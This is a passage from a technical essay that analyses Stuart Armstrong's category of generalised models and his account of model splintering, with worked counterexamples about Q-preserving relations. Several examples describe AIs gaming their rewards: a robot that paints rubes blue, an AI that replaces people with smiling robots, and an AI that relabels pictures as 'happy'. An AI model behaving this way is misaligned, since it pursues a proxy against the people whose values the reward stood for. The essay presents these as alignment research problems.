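The composite of two Q-functional relations need not be Q-functional, although Armstrong states that relations of each kind compose. Suppose r links a state x to y, which has positive weight, and to y′, which has weight 0, while p links y to z and y′ to z′, where z and z′ both have positive weight. Each relation is Q-functional, but the composite links x to both z and z′. Translated frame morphisms avoid this problem because they never link a state of positive weight to one of weight 0.

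*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* objects that none of the conditions captures the kind of relationship that matters, and gives the Bayesian update as its example. The review suggests replacing the relation with weights on pairs of states, which can be summed to recover Q0 and Q1. This would settle how a state's weight is divided among its partners, but committing and assuming still wouldn't survive the translation. As long as only pairs that match under g and h can carry weight, a state without a partner is in no weighted pair, so the sums can't recover its weight.

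### How far a map falls short

Armstrong also proposed a way to measure how far a relation r is from being Q-preserving. The length L(r) is the smallest possible sum of absolute changes to the weights in both models that makes r Q-preserving. It is 0 exactly when r is already Q-preserving, and a relation has the same length as its reverse.

Take the promise to stay home, with a weight of 1/4 on each of the four possible triples in the two-row model. Suppose first that the one-row model keeps the weights of 1/4 on its two triples. These already match their partners, but the two "out" triples have no partners, so their weights must fall to 0. The length is

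L(r) = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

Now suppose one rescales the one-row model so that its weights add up to 1. Each of its triples then has a weight of 1/2, against 1/4 for its partner. Closing these two gaps costs another 1/4 each, and the length becomes

L(r) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.

In general, if the full model has total weight 1 and the options given up have combined weight u, the length is u without rescaling and 2u with it. This is awkward because rescaling doubles the length here without changing any conditional probability.

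L(r) is also a poor guide to changes in what the agent can do. If bears have a probability of one in a million, deleting their column without rescaling gives a relation of length 0.000001, although the agent gains the ability to ensure that there are no bears. The two eight-world models from the previous section differ by 1/16 on each of the eight possible triples, so the identity relation between them has length 8 × 1/16 = 1/2. This is the same as for the promise to stay home, although the agent's abilities are the same in both models.

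### Three ways to repair the theorem

One could allow only frame morphisms in which g and h are both onto. Onto maps compose, and identity maps are onto, so finite non-empty frames still form a category with these morphisms. Armstrong's proof is then correct as it stands. But the only remaining morphisms are those that merge duplicate options, copy environments or rename things. Nobody could use them to compare a more capable agent with a less capable one, which is much of what frame morphisms are for.

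A second approach allows possible triples to have weight 0. The promise to stay home then gives a Q-preserving relation if both models put 1/2 on each "home" triple and the larger one puts 0 on each "out" triple. The same approach works for any frame morphism between non-empty frames if the environments that h misses get weight 0 and Q1 is given by Armstrong's formula. But (out, safe, w2) now has the same weight as the impossible triple (out, safe, w0), so Q no longer determines the table, and the rule ⋆ has to be stored separately.

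A generalised model can already represent the difference between an impossible triple and a possible one with weight 0. The set of states E could contain only the possible triples. Then (out, safe, w2) would be a state with weight 0, and (out, safe, w0) would not be a state. The model would no longer be feature-split, because E would not contain every combination. Armstrong's later posts would also need to change, since they drop E from the definition and treat a missing state as one with weight 0.

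Even so, this repair saves only the weaker version of the theorem. If Q0 gives bears any weight, the morphism for assuming that there are no bears isn't Q-preserving for any choice of Q1. So one could assume only what already has probability 1 in the model. The earlier test for ensurability would fail too. If bears have weight 0, going out gives probability 1 to the worlds without bears, but the table still has a bears column, so the agent can't ensure a world without bears.

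The third option is to drop the condition on Q and accept every relation that comes from a frame morphism. For finite non-empty frames, Φ then matches the morphisms between any two models one to one with those between their tables, so it is an equivalence of categories. But the weights no longer affect which morphisms exist, so any two weightings of the same table become isomorphic. Requiring relations to be Q-relational would be a compromise that keeps committing, the country road and the return to the four-world frame, but still excludes assuming.

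The third option, with L(r) recorded alongside each morphism, seems best for comparing agents. It keeps all of Garrabrant's maps and still shows when two models assign different probabilities. L(r) would need a fixed convention for the total weight, and the table, not the length, would show whether the agent had gained or lost an ability.

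## What the category captures of model splintering

C(W) loses some maps, including those that give an agent a new option. Model splintering often begins similarly, with a kind of object that the old model had no state for. Armstrong formally defined splintering in August 2020, six months before he made generalised models into a category, and his definition shows how much of splintering the category can express.

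### Refinement, refactoring and splintering

A refinement replaces an old model M0 with a new model M1 that covers at least the same situations and is better by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. A map q sends some of the new states to old ones and must reach every old state. Several new states may map to a single old state. For example, a model of ideal gases has features for pressure, volume, temperature and amount. The van der Waals equations add a feature for the volume that the molecules themselves take up, which differs from gas to gas. The map q drops this feature, so a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen under the same conditions map to the same ideal-gas state.

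Suppose the old model comes with a reward function R, which gives each old state a number. A refactoring of R is a reward function R1 on the new states with

R1(e) = R(q(e)) for every new state e that q sends to an old one.

It can take any value on the states that q leaves out. If the sorting robot earns 1 for each rube, it could learn to count red objects, smooth objects, cubes or dark objects, because in the training data these are all the same objects. Any weighted mix of these features also works if the weights add up to 1. In one of Armstrong's examples, an object scores 1 for being a cube, 0.5 for being smooth, 0.5 for being dark and −1 for being red. A rube scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1 and a blegg scores 0, so the robot makes no mistakes in training even though it penalises red. If it can see only a rube's colour, it can still score the rube correctly by inferring the other features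 from Q. But a blue, smooth, dark cube would score 2, so a robot that could paint would score highest by painting every rube blue.

This definition admits too many functions. For example, a function that counts every red object except a particular rube that arrives tomorrow would match R on all the old states. With such functions allowed, any new object would cause a disagreement, even an exact copy of an old one. So Armstrong considers only natural refactorings, which approximately match R where q applies and have a simple definition in terms of the new features. M1 splinters R if it has natural refactorings that differ by more than some tolerance on states of non-zero weight. He concedes that the definition is full of "weaselly terms". Whether a function is simple also depends on the choice of features, for example on whether a model uses temperature or the difference from a standard temperature.

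Natural refactorings don't always compose. Suppose the robot's first model has colour as its only feature, and R counts red objects. If the robot leaves the training room with only that feature, it naturally goes on counting red objects. If it later adds shape to its model, it still has no reason to change. But if it goes straight from the training model to the full one, counting cubes is just as natural, because every red object in training was a cube. Armstrong concludes that an AI should look for splintering by comparing its latest model directly with the one from training. This is awkward for a category, because its arrows always compose. Anyone who carried the robot's goal along one morphism at a time could miss the splintering.

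### When blue cubes appear

If two natural refactorings are both within ε of R(q(e)) on a state e that q sends to an old state, they differ by at most 2ε on e. They can only differ by more on states that q doesn't send to any old state. But if q is Q-preserving, those states have zero weight, because their weight can't exceed that of the empty set.

In *Generalised models as a category*, Armstrong gets around this in two steps. He first gives the new model provisional weights that make q Q-preserving, then replaces them with better ones. In his slides, he calls the replacement an "improvement" and describes most model changes as refinements followed by improvements.

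Suppose the old model has only blue eggs and red cubes, and then blue cubes turn up and make up a tenth of all objects:

| State | Old weight | Provisional weight | Improved weight | Reward by colour | Reward by shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue egg | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cube | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue cube | – | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

With the provisional weights, both reward functions average 0.4 per object. With the improved weights, counting by colour averages 0.36 and counting by shape averages 0.46. So the splintering appears when the weights are improved, and the category has no morphism for that improvement. The obvious candidate is the identity relation, but it fails because the blue egg's provisional weight of 0.6 would have to fit into its improved weight of 0.54.

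The blue cube can stay in the category if it is linked to both old states, the blue egg and the red cube, and each of those is linked to itself. This relation is Q-preserving, with 0.06 of the blue cube's weight coming from the blue egg and 0.04 from the red cube. If q instead sends the blue cube only to the blue egg, the weights don't fit, because the red cube would still have to go from 0.4 to 0.36. Every refactoring would also have to give the blue cube a reward of 0, so the choice of q would simply stipulate its reward.

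Armstrong's definition of refinement excludes this relation, since q can map each new state to only one old state. That seems unfortunate, because a new state whose partners have different rewards is a reasonable way to represent an ambiguous object. But the weights don't resolve the ambiguity. They would make a blue cube 40% rube just because 40% of the old objects were red cubes.

Armstrong also suggested using the old weights to keep an AI away from unfamiliar states. An AI that learned to tell happy humans from sad ones might replace everybody with cheerful humanoid robots, since its training data contained no robots. One of his formulas multiplies log Q by the gap between R and its highest possible value. This can't discourage the AI from replacing people. If the robots reach the highest value of R, the gap is 0, so the product is 0 for any nonzero weight. That is the highest possible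 product, because log Q is never positive when Q is a probability. Adding a multiple of log Q to R would discourage the replacement, but also everything else that is new. Armstrong expected any such penalty to be too restrictive. If time is a feature, for instance, every moment after training is unfamiliar.

### The underlying model of a morphism

The split of the blue cube's weight into 0.06 and 0.04 is part of an underlying model, which assigns weights to pairs of states. Armstrong proved in June 2021 that such a model exists for every Q-preserving relation between finite models. The underlying model has the features of both M0 and M1. Dropping one state from each pair gives a map to M0 or M1, depending on which state is dropped, and both maps are Q-preserving.

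The proof first assigns all of each old state's weight to any one of its partners, then corrects the result. For example, if the old blue egg's 0.6 goes to the new blue cube and the old red cube's 0.4 goes to the new red cube, the new blue cube has 0.5 too much, the new red cube has 0.04 too much, and the new blue egg has 0.54 too little.

The old blue egg can redirect 0.5 from the blue cube to the new blue egg, which is then only 0.04 short. The new red cube still has 0.04 to spare, but no old state is linked to both the new red cube and the new blue egg, so the weight has to go through the blue cube. The old red cube redirects 0.04 from the new red cube to the blue cube, and the old blue egg redirects 0.04 from the blue cube to the new blue egg, which makes every total correct.

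To show that such a repair always exists, Armstrong takes a new state with too much weight and collects all the states that chains of this kind can reach from it. All the weight in the collection comes from old states whose partners are all in the collection. Since r is Q-preserving, the collection's total under Q1 is at least the weight of those old states. The starting state has too much weight, so another state in the collection has too little, and a chain leads to it. Moving an amount ε along the chain reduces the total mismatch by 2ε. The mismatch has a minimum because the possible assignments form a closed and bounded set. That minimum must be 0, since otherwise another repair would lower it.

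Merging the duplicate rows of the four-world frame pairs each old triple with just one new state, so only one underlying model is possible. That model moves a probability of 1/8 from each of the eight old triples into four new states, each of which has a probability of 1/4.

Suppose, however, that someone merges the rows and also splits the bears column into black bears and brown bears. The old states "green, home, bears" and "red, home, bears" have 1/8 each. Both are linked to both of the new states "home, black bears" and "home, brown bears", which also have 1/8 each. The flows can then be

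| | Home, black bears | Home, brown bears |
|---|---|---|
| Green, home, bears | t | 1/8 − t |
| Red, home, bears | 1/8 − t | t |

for any t from 0 to 1/8. If t is 1/16, the colour of the agent's thought has nothing to do with the kind of bear. If t is 1/8, thoughts of green always go with black bears. The old model has no feature for the kind of bear and the new one has no feature for the colour, so the two together can't determine t.

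### Two assessments of the formalism

At the end of his May 2021 talk, Armstrong assessed generalised models on six points:

- The category makes little use of features.
- It leaves out improvements to Q.
- It copes well with changes to the set of states E.
- It is universal, under some definitions of the word.
- This universality is easy to achieve.
- Transitions between models are not so easy to understand, because of the gaps concerning features and improvements.

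The claim that any model can easily be expressed as a generalised model is plausible, at least for Bayesian models. Given a set of worlds with prior probabilities, one picks enough features to tell the worlds apart, takes the worlds as states and uses the prior as Q.

A natural refactoring has to be simple in terms of the features, but the condition on morphisms doesn't mention them. For example, if blue eggs and red cubes each have weight 1/2, the relation that swaps them is an isomorphism, even though it turns every blegg into a rube. Feature-split relations partly fix this by keeping the groups of features separate, but they are just as unconstrained within each group.

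Armstrong seems to overstate how freely E can change, since states can appear or disappear freely only if they have no weight. His last point is the most damaging, because he built the formalism partly to make transitions understandable.

Morgan Rogers, the category theorist who reviewed generalised models in May 2022, was certain that nobody had yet identified the right class of morphisms. Rogers hoped the category would eventually yield theorems showing that some ways of updating a model are safe and that others can't be, but such theorems depend on the choice of morphisms. Rogers also found the restriction to finite models frustrating. Some of Armstrong's weaker conditions refer to the probability of individual states, and when a quantity like temperature varies continuously, each value typically has probability 0.

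Rogers suggested replacing relations with joint distributions that have Q0 and Q1 as their totals. The underlying model would then be the morphism. In the bear example, each value of t would give a different morphism. Rogers warned that the totals might not exist when a distribution covers only some sets of states.

The proposal handles the promise to stay home less well. Suppose the four possible triples of the two-row model have probability 1/4 each, and the two triples of the one-row model have 1/2 each. Half of the weight in the larger model is on going out, and a joint distribution has to match it with triples in the smaller model, which all involve staying home. One can pair "out, safe" with "home, safe" and "out, bears" with "home, bears", and the totals come out right, but then going out corresponds to staying home. Without the rescaling, the totals differ and no joint distribution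 exists.

Any two models with the same positive total have a joint distribution, found by multiplying the weights of each pair of states and dividing by the total. A model of gases and a model of bears with equal totals would therefore always have a morphism between them. Q-preserving relations already have this defect, because the relation that links every state of one model to every state of the other is Q-preserving whenever the totals match. The important question is which morphism to choose, and neither version of the category helps answer it.

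Armstrong himself had doubts about the categorical approach. In the comments on *Generalised models as a category*, he wrote that his opinion of category theory had changed a bit, because he had learned from the exercise how general relations could connect different models. But when a reader offered to work out the category's structure and asked what would convince him of its value, he replied that he would work on practical questions of splintering first and then see whether the formalism was useful for them.

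### Later work

Armstrong collected five of his posts on generalised models into a sequence, which ends in July 2021 and leaves out the one on Cartesian frames. Garrabrant was also moving on from Cartesian frames. His paper with Herrmann and Lopez-Wild came out in 2021, but the Topos Institute's programme lists him as speaking about finite factored sets at the summit where Armstrong explained the connection between their frameworks.

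A finite factored set is a finite set with several ways of dividing it into parts, called factors, such that choosing one part from each factor always picks out exactly one element. The eight worlds of the eight-world frame form one, with colour, walking and bears as the factors. Garrabrant uses such sets to work out which things come before others. Going out depends only on the walking factor, while meeting a bear on a walk depends on both walking and bears. The factors behind going out are among those behind meeting a bear, so going out counts as earlier. Unlike the rows of a Cartesian frame, none of these factors belongs to an agent. *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl’s Theory of Time*, an essay on the philosophy behind this, gives "factored space models" as the newer name for finite factored sets.

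Armstrong turned to what a machine should do once its goals have splintered. He and Rebecca Gorman distinguished model splintering, in which concepts break down between world-models, from value splintering, in which the goal itself stops being valid. He called the remedy concept extrapolation. On AXRP, he illustrated the problem with pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". An AI rewarded for pictures labelled "happy" learns to change the text. Expression and text had always matched, but the AI can now produce an unsmiling face marked "happy".

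Both frameworks are useful here. In a Cartesian frame, the AI has gained a new row, and the frame morphism from its old table to the new one misses that row. In a generalised model, the unsmiling "happy" picture is a state that previously had no weight. Either way, the change isn't Q-preserving.

In 2026 Armstrong proposed a research programme or company to work on value generalisation, the ability to extend human values correctly to situations that neither people nor the AI have met before. His *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026) contrasts this with empirical generalisation, which only has to keep a model useful for predicting and influencing the world. Science could refine the concept of heat and discard vitalism, but an AI with the goal of avoiding human suffering can't drop "suffering" when the concept becomes inconvenient. It has to redefine the concept, and observation alone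 won't settle how. Armstrong expects this work to make AIs more capable as well, and argues for doing it early, while they are weaker and easier to control.

The plan requires the AI to recognise when its situation has become unfamiliar in a way that matters for its values, choose the features relevant to the decision, and then reach a good decision, revisiting the earlier steps if necessary. As evidence of progress, Armstrong cites ACE, an algorithm that learned to tell tanks from dark skies although every tank in its training pictures stood under clouds. He admits that an ordinary image model trained on enough pictures of tanks and forests could probably do the same, but its success would only show that the test had become familiar.

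The category handled the choice of features worst, and Armstrong regards this as a weakness of language models too. According to an old story, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described the scene to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as Diogenes gripping a small, pale fellow by the neck and arguing that he was too stupid to be human. The model replied that the fellow was clearly human. It noticed the resemblance to the story and recommended using a chicken instead, but didn't consider that the fellow might be a chicken. A single conversation is weak evidence about language models in general, but it shows how much a verdict can depend on the features in the description.

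The 2026 posts still describe an agent's model by its features and a probability distribution Q, but they use neither morphisms nor Cartesian frames. Armstrong now warns readers, "Don't be too attached to mathematical rigour here". He thinks highly formal alignment plans are often the sloppiest, because their proofs hold only as long as the formal terms keep their meaning in the world. If somebody defines "informed human feedback" precisely and the AI finds a new way to inform people, the proof may no longer be about what mattered. He also says that model splintering occurs when an agent merely realises it has extra options, since the features in its model include its own actions.
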